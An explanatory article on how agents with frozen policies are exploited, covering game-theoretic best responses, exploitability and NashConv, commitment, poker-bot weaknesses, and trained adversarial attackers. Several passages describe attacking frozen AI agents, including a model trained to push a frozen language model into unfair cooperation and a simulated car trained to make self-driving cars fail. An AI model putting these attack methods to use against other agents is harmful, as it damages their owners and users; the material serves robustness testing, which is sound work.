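# How agents with fixed policies are exploited by other agents

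## What a fixed policy is and why deployed agents have one

An agent is a person, program or machine that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Most software agents acquire their policy during training and are then used with the policy fixed, so later experience doesn't update it. Game theorists and computer scientists study what happens when such an agent meets others with different interests. The others can watch it, work out how it responds and choose their own actions accordingly. Researchers have also trained programs to do this, and these programs have beaten strong agents in simulated robot contests and in the board game Go.

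Two coffee stalls on a town square illustrate the main ideas. Each morning, both stalls post a price, high or low. If both charge the high price, each earns 60 euros that day, and if both charge the low price, each earns 40. If only one charges the low price, it draws the crowd and earns 90, while the other earns 10. One owner has handed the pricing to a program, while the other, the rival, sets prices by hand.

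The program's reward, which measures how well it is doing, is the day's earnings. Since the stalls meet again every morning, the program's goal is to maximize its total reward over many days, usually with later days counting for a little less. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) calls a single game played many times a repeated game. It is a special case of a Markov game, in which the agents move through a set of states and their joint actions determine each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next state. The stalls' game is a prisoner's dilemma, because on any single day the low price earns more whatever the other stall does, yet both stalls earn more if both keep their prices high than if both go low.

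The owner could develop the program's policy through self-play, in which the program sets prices in a simulation against current or earlier copies of itself and is adjusted towards whatever earns more. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which means learning from rewards by trial and error. Self-play needs no human opponents, but the program meets only opponents that resemble it. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) urge caution with self-play for a related reason. It assumes that better policies beat worse ones, but they found otherwise weak policies that beat strong ones.

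### Reacting to history and learning from it

The program's simplest policy is to charge the high price every day, regardless of what happened before. A rival who notices will charge the low price and earn 90 a day, while the program earns 10.

A fixed policy can also react to its rival. Tit-for-tat, a well-known strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, starts with the high price and then copies whatever the rival charged the day before. Another strategy, Pavlov, also starts high, then charges the high price after any day on which the two stalls charged the same and the low price after any day on which they differed. Prices under either policy may move up and down for weeks, but the program is not learning, because the same recent history leads to the same price in the first week and in the tenth year. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues therefore class both strategies as stationary. *Multi-agent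 cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) represents all policies of this kind as five probabilities: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The policy is fixed as long as those five numbers don't change, even if its behaviour varies from round to round.

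A learning agent changes the probabilities with which it chooses its actions. For example, a pricing program might review its earnings every Sunday and become more likely to choose the prices that earned well. The same recent history can then lead to a different price in March than in January, so a rival who worked out in January how to beat the program may find the method useless by March.

The boundary between fixed and learning agents depends partly on how we describe them. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues represent a learner as a function that turns its history of observations into a policy, but they note that one could instead map histories straight to actions. Under that description, the Sunday review is another reactive rule with a very long memory. The distinction still matters in practice because a learning agent can drift from the version its developers tested, and an opponent who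 wants to predict it has to track what it has learned.

### Where language-model agents belong

A language model is a neural network that produces text in response to text, and its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in training and then usually freeze them. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, part of Anthropic's customer documentation, each model ID refers to one snapshot whose weights the company does not update, and a newer version gets a new ID. Behaviour can still differ slightly because the company changes the surrounding systems, such as safety classifiers and request routing.

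A language model with frozen weights can still change its behaviour in response to its input, which is called in-context adaptation. If the owner gives the pricing job to a language model and shows it last month's prices, the model may detect that the rival undercuts on Saturdays and adjust. The change lasts only while that information is in the input, unless the agent keeps notes. *Memento-Skills* (2026) describes a system built on such notes. It starts from the premise that cost and complexity keep most language-model agents frozen in use, so they can adapt only through the prompt, the context or a memory.

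Notes can greatly affect how well a frozen model performs. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, who work for a company that makes agent memory, gave two frozen models 97 tasks with simulated bank customers, four attempts at each. After an attempt, the agent wrote down a rule that it could look up later. Mistral Large succeeded 1.6 times as often as it did without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded or failed, and 2.6 times as often when it received a full correction after each failure. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents were repeating the same tasks, and the corrections contained the right actions, so the experiment is better evidence that notes change what a frozen model does than that they make it more capable on new tasks. Notes can also mislead a model. *Task-Specific Agent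 Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) gives the example of a rule for repairing one kind of programming error that later enters the prompts for unrelated tasks through a shared memory.

So a language-model agent with frozen weights is closer to tit-for-tat than to the program with the Sunday review. *Memento-Skills* formalizes this by counting the agent's memory as part of the state, so the agent applies one unchanging rule to both the task and everything in its notes. The agent appears to be learning to an observer who sees the task but not the notes.

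An experiment by Weis and colleagues shows that an agent that adapts in context can still be exploited. They trained a sequence model, the type of network that underlies language models, to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against randomly drawn five-number policies. It learned to identify its opponent during a 100-round game and settle on a good reply. They then froze the model's weights and trained a new agent against it alone. The new agent learned to exploit the way the model adapted, pushed it into cooperating on unfair terms and took the larger share of the reward. This was a small network in a two-action game, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, but the reason the attack was possible is more general.

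### How a two-player game becomes a one-player problem

The attacker, written α, is an agent that chooses its behaviour to exploit another agent, the victim, written ν. In state $s$ they choose actions $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$, and the game's transition function $T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next. As long as the victim might do anything, the attacker cannot tell where its own action will lead.

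Now fix the victim's policy, so that $\pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)$ is the unchanging probability of each of its actions in each state. The attacker can average over those actions:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The same averaging gives the attacker's expected reward for each action. The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek, 2026) writes the sum in this form and describes the step as absorbing the opponents' behaviour into the environment. At the coffee stalls, suppose the program answers an undercut with the low price nine times in ten. If the rival undercut yesterday and goes high today, the program will go low with probability 0.9, and both stalls will be high with probability 0.1. The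 rival can therefore treat the program's pricing as part of the environment.

The attacker then faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent in an environment whose rules do not change. A Markov decision process always has an optimal policy, and *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) uses this fact to define the best response, the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. If the attacker knows $T_\alpha$ and the rewards, it can compute the best response by value iteration. It starts with an estimate of the total future reward for every action in every state. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, until the estimates settle. In each state, it then takes the action with the highest estimate.

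An attacker rarely knows $T_\alpha$, because it rarely knows the victim's policy. Gleave and colleagues assume that the attacker can play against the victim as often as it likes and see what the victim does, but cannot see the victim's weights. This is enough for reinforcement learning, which learns from the consequences of actions and doesn't need a formula for them. Q-learning, for example, provably finds the optimal policy for a small problem if the learner tries every action in every state often enough. The proof requires the laws of the environment to stay constant, and they do when the victim's policy is fixed. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that if the victim is also learning, the attacker's environment changes and the guarantee no longer holds.

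If the victim reacts to history, the state has to include as much of the past as the victim uses. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that against opponents who remember a limited number of rounds, at least one best response depends on no more rounds than they remember. So against tit-for-tat or Pavlov, the rival only needs to track yesterday's prices, and the best responses are short enough to work out by hand.

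A rival who cares about the long run does best against tit-for-tat by keeping its price high, which earns it 60 a day. Charging the low price every day earns 90 on the first day and 40 a day after that, and alternating between the two prices averages 50. The same rival does best against Pavlov by charging the low price every day. Pavlov then alternates between the high and low prices, so the rival earns 90 and 40 in turn, an average of 65, while the program using Pavlov averages 25. But both policies earn 60 a day against copies of themselves, each other and a rival who never cuts prices, so an owner who ran only those tests would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

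Fixing a policy gives an attacker a problem it knows how to tackle, but a fixed policy does not always lose. How much the attacker can win depends on the policy. In large games the attacker can only approximate a best response, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit.

### Why developers test a system and then freeze it

Developers accept this exposure for good reasons. Gleave and colleagues write that standard practice in safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A test result describes the policy that was tested, so if the policy keeps changing, the result goes out of date at a point nobody can identify exactly.

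Medical regulation illustrates this reasoning. In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noted that the machine-learning software it had cleared as medical devices was typically "locked" before it went on sale. It observed that an algorithm that keeps learning may give a different output for the same input than it gave at clearance. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reported in December 2024 that devices on the market were still locked. The rules have since loosened a little. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can now submit a plan of intended changes in advance and make the changes it covers without a new marketing application for each.

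Cost is another reason deployed agents have fixed policies. According to Tablan and colleagues, updating a language model's weights requires training infrastructure and a new round of evaluation and safety checks, and the model may lose old abilities as it gains new ones. They conclude that many organisations cannot afford such updates.

Some deployed agents are retrained often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. Each version still goes through a set of tests before release and then stays fixed until the next one replaces it. Frequent releases give an attacker less time to study any one version. Retraining on users' reactions also gives users some influence over how later versions behave.

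### Exploiting and undermining

The rival who charges the low price against Pavlov exploits the program, because the rival earns more by doing so. An attacker may also want the victim to do badly and care little about its own earnings. Suppose a landlord who wants the program's stall gone pays the rival to always charge the low price. Against tit-for-tat, each stall then earns 40 euros a day instead of the 60 it could have earned. The rival gives up 20 euros a day to undermine the program, even though tit-for-tat offered it nothing to exploit. Such an attacker solves the same one-player problem, with the victim's losses as the reward instead of its own earnings.

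Both kinds of attack occur in practical settings such as electricity markets and simulated driving. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, cites electricity markets that set prices by a known optimisation procedure. An owner of power plants can time their maintenance to move the price in its own favour, as the energy company Enron legally did. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) gives an example of undermining, in which a simulated car was trained to make self-driving cars with frozen weights fail at a junction. It learned to veer off the road for much of the crossing, which presented the other cars with confusing images. Manheim's definition of a multi-agent failure does not require malice. It covers any agent that can do well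 in some settings but comes to harm its own results because of what other agents do.

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so exploiting an opponent is the same as undermining it. Each player also has a best guarantee, which is the best result it can secure against any opponent. A policy's exploitability is the most it can fall short of that guarantee, so a large exploitability means that a safer policy was available.

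A loss is harder to interpret when agents' interests partly overlap. Gleave and colleagues limited their experiments to zero-sum games because, they note, even the optimal driving policy may be exploitable. A car that always brakes for drivers who push in will lose time to them, but if it never braked it would eventually cause a collision.

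## How much a fixed policy can lose: definitions and calculations

To say how much a fixed policy can lose, we need a result to compare it with. In a two-player zero-sum game, the benchmark comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928. Let $u(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the average amount that player 1 wins from player 2 when they use the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. A cautious player 1 picks the policy whose worst result is highest. A cautious player 2 picks the policy that keeps player 1's best result as low as possible. Von Neumann's minimax theorem says that both calculations give the same number, provided the players may choose their actions at random:

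$$\max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \min_{\pi_2}\max_{\pi_1} u(\pi_1,\pi_2) = v^*$$

This number, $v^*$, is the value of the game to player 1. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) argues that sophisticated players who meet repeatedly should average about this much, because anyone who gets less can switch to a policy that guarantees it.

### Exploitability and NashConv

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measure a policy by how far its worst result falls short of the game value:

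$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s average winnings, $v_i^*$ is the value of the game to that player, and $\pi_{-i}$ is the opponent's policy. For a pair of policies, NashConv is $\delta_1 + \delta_2$, and exploitability is half of that. Both can be calculated without knowing the game value, because $v_1^*$ and $v_2^*$ cancel in a zero-sum game. NashConv is then what a best response wins against player 1's policy plus what a best response wins against player 2's.

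Take rock-paper-scissors with a stake of one euro a round. The game is symmetric, so its value is zero. Suppose a program plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%. It breaks even against a uniformly random opponent, because each of its actions then wins as often as it loses. It also breaks even against a copy of itself. But an opponent who always plays paper beats rock in half of the rounds and loses to scissors in a quarter of them:

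$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 + 0.25 \times (-1) = 0.25$$

An opponent that always played rock would break even on average, and one that always played scissors would lose 0.25 euros a round, so paper is the best response. The program's exploitability is 0.25 euros a round. If both players use this program, NashConv is 0.5. Testing the program against the random opponent would not reveal the problem, even over a million rounds.

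Published exploitability numbers need to be compared with care because researchers define the term differently. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, treat exploitability and NashConv as the same thing, so their definition gives 0.5 for this program. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the larger of the two players' shortfalls, which is 0.25.

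### Why an equilibrium policy is safe against one opponent

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only its own. Conitzer explains that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium policies are exactly the ones that secure the game value. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy is to play each action with probability one third. An attacker who knows that a program uses this policy can expect no better than to break even, no matter how long the program keeps it.

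The attacker must not be able to predict the individual actions, though. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) points out that a player who has to commit to one side loses the full stake, while one who mixes evenly would break even on average. A fixed policy has the same weakness if it always does the same thing in the same situation, or if it randomizes but an attacker can predict its random numbers.

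An equilibrium policy is safe, but it may fail to exploit a weak opponent's mistakes. Uniform play in rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock. In Leduc poker, a simplified version of the game, Timbers and colleagues found that a near-equilibrium policy beat a poorly trained agent but won only 30% of what a best response could have won. However, a player who tries to exploit mistakes takes a risk. Always playing paper earns 0.25 euros a round from the rock-heavy program, but loses one euro a round to anyone who answers with scissors. *StratFormer* (2026), which trains a poker agent to model its opponents, also notes that a best response can be highly exploitable if the model of the opponent is wrong.

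### Why the guarantee fails with more players or shared interests

Suppose three people each show heads or tails. If all three match, nobody pays. Otherwise the odd one out pays one euro to each of the others. Everyone choosing at random with equal chances is an equilibrium, because if two players do this, the third averages zero whatever it does. Now suppose one player is a program fixed at equal chances, and the other two always show heads. The program shows tails half of the time and pays two euros each time it does, so it loses one euro a round on average. Neither of the others could have gained by switching alone, but together they gain an average of 50 cents each per round. A player who noticed the pattern could start showing heads and stop paying.

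Martin and Sandholm extend NashConv to any number of players by adding up what each could gain by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The sum is zero exactly when the policies form an equilibrium. For the three coin players, it is zero when all of them choose at random, even though two of them can together take the third one's money. With three or more players, then, a NashConv of zero does not guarantee that any one player is safe from the others.

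Two players whose interests partly overlap can also do badly when each follows an equilibrium policy. When two cyclists meet on a narrow path, both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right. A delivery robot that always keeps right will therefore collide with a cyclist who keeps left, although each is following an equilibrium policy. This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, describe equilibrium policies in such games as interchangeable, meaning that one player's policy from one equilibrium and the other player's policy from another also form an equilibrium, with the same payoffs.

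Korzhyk and colleagues also give an example in which limiting an opponent's gains differs from limiting one's own losses. A defender has one guard for three targets, which are equally attractive to the attacker but have different payoffs for the defender. Guarding each target with probability 1/3 minimizes the attacker's payoff, but the defender maximizes its own worst-case payoff by guarding them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. In a zero-sum game, a single policy would achieve both aims.

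In the coffee stall example, a policy can have zero exploitability and still earn less because of a rival. A program that charges the low price every day is guaranteed 40 euros a day. No policy can guarantee more, because the rival may also charge the low price every day. Always charging the high price can bring in as little as 10 euros a day, which is 30 below the guarantee. Pavlov can fall to an average of 25, which is 15 below. Tit-for-tat never averages less than 40 in the long run, so its long-run exploitability is zero. After the first undercut, the rival can undercut it again only by first charging the high price on a day when tit-for-tat charges the low one, and tit-for-tat earns 90 that day. Yet the rival who is paid to undermine tit-for-tat still costs it 20 euros a day. Exploitability does not count the gains lost when players who could both benefit from cooperating fail to do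 so.

### When being fixed helps

A fixed policy can also benefit its owner, because other agents have to adapt to it. In the game below, a leader chooses the row and a follower chooses the column. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first, then the follower's. Conitzer analyses the same game with every leader payoff lower by one.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

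If both players choose at the same time, the leader should play Top, which gives the leader one more than Bottom whatever the follower does. The follower can foresee this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. Suppose instead that the leader can commit to Bottom before the follower chooses. The follower then prefers Right, and the leader gets 3. A promise to play Bottom would not work, because once the follower has chosen Right, the leader would rather play Top and get 4. A follower who expects this will play Left.

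The leader can do even better by committing to probabilities. If it plays Top and Bottom half of the time each, the follower expects 0.5 from either column. If the follower chooses Right, the leader gets

$$0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 3 = 3.5$$

This is the commitment value of the game, the most the leader can get by announcing a strategy first and letting the follower choose its best response. It depends on how the follower breaks the tie, since the leader would get only 1.5 if the follower chose Left. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) therefore distinguishes between the highest and lowest payoffs a leader can get from a commitment. In this game the leader can remove the uncertainty by playing Bottom 51% of the time, which makes Right strictly better for the follower and gives the leader 3.49. But if the leader errs by two percentage points and plays Top 51% of the time, the follower goes Left and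 the leader gets 1.51. An owner who is unsure of the follower's payoffs should leave some margin, which sacrifices little here, since playing Bottom 60% of the time still gives the leader 3.4.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, commitment never gives the leader a lower payoff than ordinary equilibrium play because, as Korzhyk and colleagues note, the leader can always commit to its equilibrium policy. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) found that in the general case, the range of payoffs open to a leader is at least as good as that player's range in equilibrium. Commitment gains the leader nothing in a two-player zero-sum game, where the commitment value equals the game value. Against some followers that are still learning, a leader can get more than the commitment value.

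Commitment works only if the leader cannot go back on its policy and the follower can observe it. Freezing an agent's weights largely meets the first condition, and other agents can meet the second by watching how the agent behaves. Korzhyk and colleagues describe an early practical use at Los Angeles International Airport, where a system randomised road checkpoints and dog patrols on the assumption that attackers would study the schedule before acting. They also proved that, in security games where a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the best commitment is also an equilibrium policy, so the defender loses nothing by using it even if attackers don't study the schedule. This is no longer guaranteed if the attacker can strike several targets at once.

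Tit-for-tat at the coffee stall is a commitment of this kind, since a rival who understands it does best by keeping prices high. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast between language models. It used reinforcement learning to train a small model against a frozen opponent in a game called Trust-and-Split, and the opponent's policy determined whether exploiting it was worthwhile. When the opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the small model's reward rose during training while the opponent's fell. When the opponent followed a policy similar to tit-for-tat, the model trained against it learned to cooperate, because that was its best response.

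### How much poker programs could lose

Poker let researchers calculate how much well-built programs could lose. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players hold two private cards each, and up to five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. Before each hand, one player puts in a fixed amount called the big blind, and the other puts in half as much. Players can then bet any number of chips, up to all they have. The game has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, so nobody can compute an exact best response. For years, researchers could compare programs only by playing them against each other. In the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition, each match among the top three programs had a winning margin of less than 0.024 big blinds per hand.

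Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, asked how close these poker programs were to equilibrium and how much they lost in the full game because their developers had simplified it. The developers had all used card abstraction, which treats hands of similar strength as identical, and betting abstraction, which allows only a few bet sizes. They computed a near-equilibrium for the simplified game and added a procedure to translate real situations into simplified ones.

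Lisý and Bowling's method, local best response, plays ordinary hands against the program under test. It uses the program's policy to work out what the program is likely to be holding:

1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of private cards the program could hold.
2. After each action by the program, it multiplies the probability of each pair by the chance that the program would have taken that action with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
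3. When its own turn comes, it goes through all the ways the remaining shared cards could fall and calculates its chance of winning the hand.
4. It estimates the value of calling and of several bet sizes, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards. It takes the best option, or folds if no option has a positive value.

Let $P$ be the chips in the pot, $c$ the cost of calling and $w$ the chance of winning. Calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. For a bet of $b$ chips on top of the call, let $f$ be the chance that the program folds and $w'$ the chance of beating the hands with which it stays in. The bet is worth

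$$fP + (1-f)\,[\,w'(P+b) - (1-w')(c+b)\,]$$

Suppose the pot holds 10 chips, there is nothing to call and the chance of winning is 60%. Checking (passing without a bet) is worth 6 chips. A bet of 10 chips might make the program fold half the time and leave a 45% chance of winning if it calls. That bet is worth $5 + 0.5 \times (9 - 5.5) = 6.75$ chips, so local best response chooses the bet.

Local best response follows the rules of poker, so it cannot win more on average than a true best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on how much the program can lose on average. It needs the program's probabilities for every hand the program might hold, so Lisý and Bowling had to ask the developers for help. An opponent at the table would have to estimate those probabilities from play.

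They first tried the method on simple policies, including one that always calls. Its exploitability is easy to work out by hand. In the competition each player starts a hand with 200 big blinds. The best response waits until all the shared cards are on the table and then bets everything if its chance of winning is above one half. This happens in about half of all hands. In those hands the chance of winning ranges from 50% to 100%, so the best response wins about three quarters of them and loses a quarter:

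$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \left(\tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \times 200 = 50$$

Always calling loses about 50 big blinds per hand. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet from the first round, because it bet everything as soon as it was a slight favourite instead of waiting for more cards. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the third round to bet, it won 49.

The table shows how much local best response won from the more serious programs, in big blinds per hand. The middle column is for a version that could only fold or call, and the last column shows the most that any version won. For comparison, a player who folds every hand loses 0.75, since it gives up the big blind in half the hands and half a big blind in the others.

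| Program | Fold and call only | Most won by any version |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1.05 | 5.06 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 0.72 | 4.79 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 0.52 | 4.02 |
| Act1 2016 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Large program without card abstraction | −0.42 | 2.40 |

All four programs with card abstraction could lose more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times as much as a player who folds every hand. Two of them, Slumbot and Act1, had come second and third in the 2016 competition. Slumbot beat Act1 but was easier to exploit, so the match results didn't rank the two by exploitability.

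Card abstraction caused most of the losses. Local best response won most of its money using only bets of the size of the pot or of all its chips. The programs' simplified games almost always included these sizes, so the programs seldom had to translate an unfamiliar bet. The program without card abstraction was instead vulnerable to unfamiliar bet sizes, because it was built with only four actions: fold, call, bet the pot and bet everything. When local best response used the same four, it lost 0.54 per hand, although a full best response with those actions would have won 0.09. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2.40 per hand. Programs have improved since then. Timbers and colleagues name two later ones, DeepStack and Libratus, that beat professional players and have theoretical guarantees of approaching equilibrium.

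### Training an attacker to find the weakness

Local best response relies on an assumption about how poker hands continue, so it cannot be applied directly to other games. Timbers and colleagues instead freeze the policy they want to test and train a new agent against it by reinforcement learning. They call this agent an approximate best response. It has a neural network that estimates which actions are promising and how the game will end. Before each action, the agent also searches ahead by sampling the opponent's hidden cards according to their probability given the frozen policy, playing the game forward from there and averaging the results. The method suits almost any two-player zero-sum game, as long as the possible hidden information fits in a computer's memory.

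Researchers checked the approximate best response, a trained attacker, against exact calculations in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. The victims were agents trained with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. The attacker found 93% of the true NashConv in poker and 97% in the dice game. Both victims were slightly more exploitable than an agent that acts at random. A larger poker game with four kinds of action was used to compare the trained attacker with local best response on simple policies. Local best response found 99% of the weakness of a policy that always calls, while the trained attacker found 69%. Against random play, the trained attacker found 99% and local best response only 65%. Both methods give lower bounds, so the larger result is the better estimate, and which method produces it depends on the victim.

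A failed attack is harder to interpret than a successful one. Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program with AlphaZero, a method that combines self-play with search, and attacked versions of it from different stages of training. The attacker learned to exploit the version from 50,000 training steps, but not those from 100,000 or more. The later versions may have been sounder, but the researchers suspected that the attacker had never won a game and so had no successes to learn from. The failed attacks give a lower bound of zero on how much those versions can lose, so they don't rule out large losses to a better attacker.

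Timbers and colleagues also object to exploitability itself. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns, because a perfect opponent beats both every time, yet the first is clearly the better player. They suggest also measuring how hard an agent is to exploit, for example by how much training the attacker needs. That would separate the two chess programs, but the result would depend on the attacker's method and luck. The objection is also weaker in games like poker, where the amount lost distinguishes a small weakness from a large one. The worst case matters most to someone who expects determined attackers, but if the opponents are ordinary, it also matters how likely they are to stumble on the losing line.

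### How researchers measure exploitability in 2026

Researchers still compute exploitability exactly when the game is small enough. In *NashDreamer* (2026), they list every situation a player can tell apart, query the trained network for its action probabilities in each one, and then work backwards from the end of the game to find the best reply to those probabilities. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé et al., 2025) made this practical for five games with millions of such situations, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

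Rudolph and colleagues compared exact exploitability across 7,000 training runs and found that simple self-play methods, when properly tuned, did at least as well as the more elaborate ones they tested. This was surprising because many researchers had assumed that simple self-play fails in games with hidden information, where the policies can keep adapting to each other without settling and end up highly exploitable. However, they tested only a few of the many alternatives, and four of their five games were similar. They also warn against relying on very small games, where a policy can do well by learning a handful of situations precisely, or on head-to-head matches, where A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A, as in rock, paper, scissors.

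Exact measurement still covers only a small part of the field. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested search algorithms on more than 400 games but reported exploitability for only three (Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and an even smaller poker game). In the other games, it ranked the algorithms by tournament results. The paper also shows that a sensible-looking feature can make an agent easier to exploit. Adding a component that guessed the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability in Leduc poker from about 0.91 to 1.21, because an opponent could now mislead the agent through its choice of actions.

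For larger games, researchers train an attacker against the frozen policy. *NashPG* (2025) trains a new attacker for 10,000 updates at each checkpoint and also uses head-to-head matches. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which presents an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, trains a separate attacker for each seat because a player's position may affect how much it can win.

Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, checked how accurately such an attacker measures exploitability. The game was an auction in which two bidders compete for a company whose worth neither knows. In a small version of the game, Naboulsi built policies of known exploitability by mixing an equilibrium policy with random play. The trained attacker's estimate was 0.039 when the true exploitability was 0.043, and 0.903 when it was 0.900. Below about 0.04, the estimates were too low. For example, the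 estimate was 0.011 when the true figure was 0.020.

Naboulsi then tested an auction with about $6 \times 10^{14}$ possible histories, where each bidder has eight separate estimates of the company's worth. The attacker scored 0.999 against random bidding and 0.071 against a naive bidder, who ignores the fact that the winner is often the one who overestimated most. It found no way to exploit the trained policies. Longer training and a larger network did not change its scores against the two simpler bidders, which suggests that the attacker was not too weak in general. But in tests with three estimates per bidder, its scores were reliable only above about 0.10, and nobody could check their reliability with eight. The trained policies might therefore still lose 0.10 or somewhat more to a perfect opponent, so Naboulsi reports the result as a lower bound.

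All of these measurements assume that the agent has one definite policy to test. An agent that searches during play may not have one, because its earlier searches can affect what it does later in the same game. *Student of Games* (2021) presents such an agent and runs its search through the whole game several times with different random seeds, measuring the exploitability of each resulting policy. If the lowest and highest figures are close together, they give a good estimate. Language models raise a similar difficulty. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) gives a model a table of payoffs, asks it to write down probabilities for both players and calculates how exploitable those probabilities are. This tests whether the model can work out a solution to the game, but a model that writes down the right probabilities may still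 choose its actions differently when it plays.

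## How agents that keep learning can be exploited: results from game theory

An owner whose program keeps losing to the same trick could let the program keep learning. This stops some attacks, because the program drops actions that keep losing. But a learning agent still follows an update rule, which determines how its policy changes in response to results. An attacker who knows that rule can choose actions partly for how they will affect the agent's later behavior. Game theorists have worked out how much an attacker can earn this way from several common types of learner.

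### Regret and how learners keep it low

Most of these results concern learners that keep their regret low. Regret is how much more a learner would have earned by playing the best single action in every round, against the same actions by its opponent. Suppose a program plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors for one euro a round and wins 5 euros. Against the same 100 actions, it would have won 20 euros by always playing paper, broken even with scissors, and lost 20 euros with rock. Its regret is 20 minus 5, or 15 euros.

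A no-regret learner is one whose regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. For example, its regret might be 100 euros after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 euros after a million, so that its average regret falls from one cent a round to a tenth of a cent.

Many no-regret learners are mean-based, which means that they rarely play an action whose total so far is well below the best one. After the 100 rounds above, a mean-based learner would probably play paper. A popular example is multiplicative weights, which plays action $b$ with probability

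$$\frac{e^{\eta R_b}}{\sum_{b'} e^{\eta R_{b'}}}$$

where $R_b$ is the total that $b$ would have earned so far. The step size $\eta$ sets how strongly the learner reacts to differences between the totals.

Swap regret, a stricter measure, is the most a learner could have gained by replacing each of its actions with another, using the same replacement every time it played that action. Suppose the program played rock in 30 of the 100 rounds and lost all 30 to paper. Playing scissors in those rounds would have turned a loss of 30 euros into a win of 30, so the swap regret is at least 60 euros. The opponent seems to have known when the program would play rock, and comparing the program's results with those of a single action doesn't show this. A no-swap-regret learner is one whose swap regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

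A program can have low regret and still earn little, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have acted the same way whatever the program did. At the coffee stalls, a program that always charges the high price earns 60 euros a day from a rival who plays tit-for-tat. The low price would have earned 90 against those same prices, so the program's regret grows by 30 euros a day. A no-regret learner will therefore end up charging the low price almost every day, and both stalls will earn about 40.

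### What an attacker can secure against any no-regret learner

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied an attacker that knows both players' payoffs and plays against a no-regret learner. They proved that the attacker can average as close as it likes to the commitment value, the most a leader can get by announcing a strategy first, provided that each of the learner's actions is sometimes better than any mixture of the others. The attacker can do this with a fixed policy that plays the same probabilities in every round.

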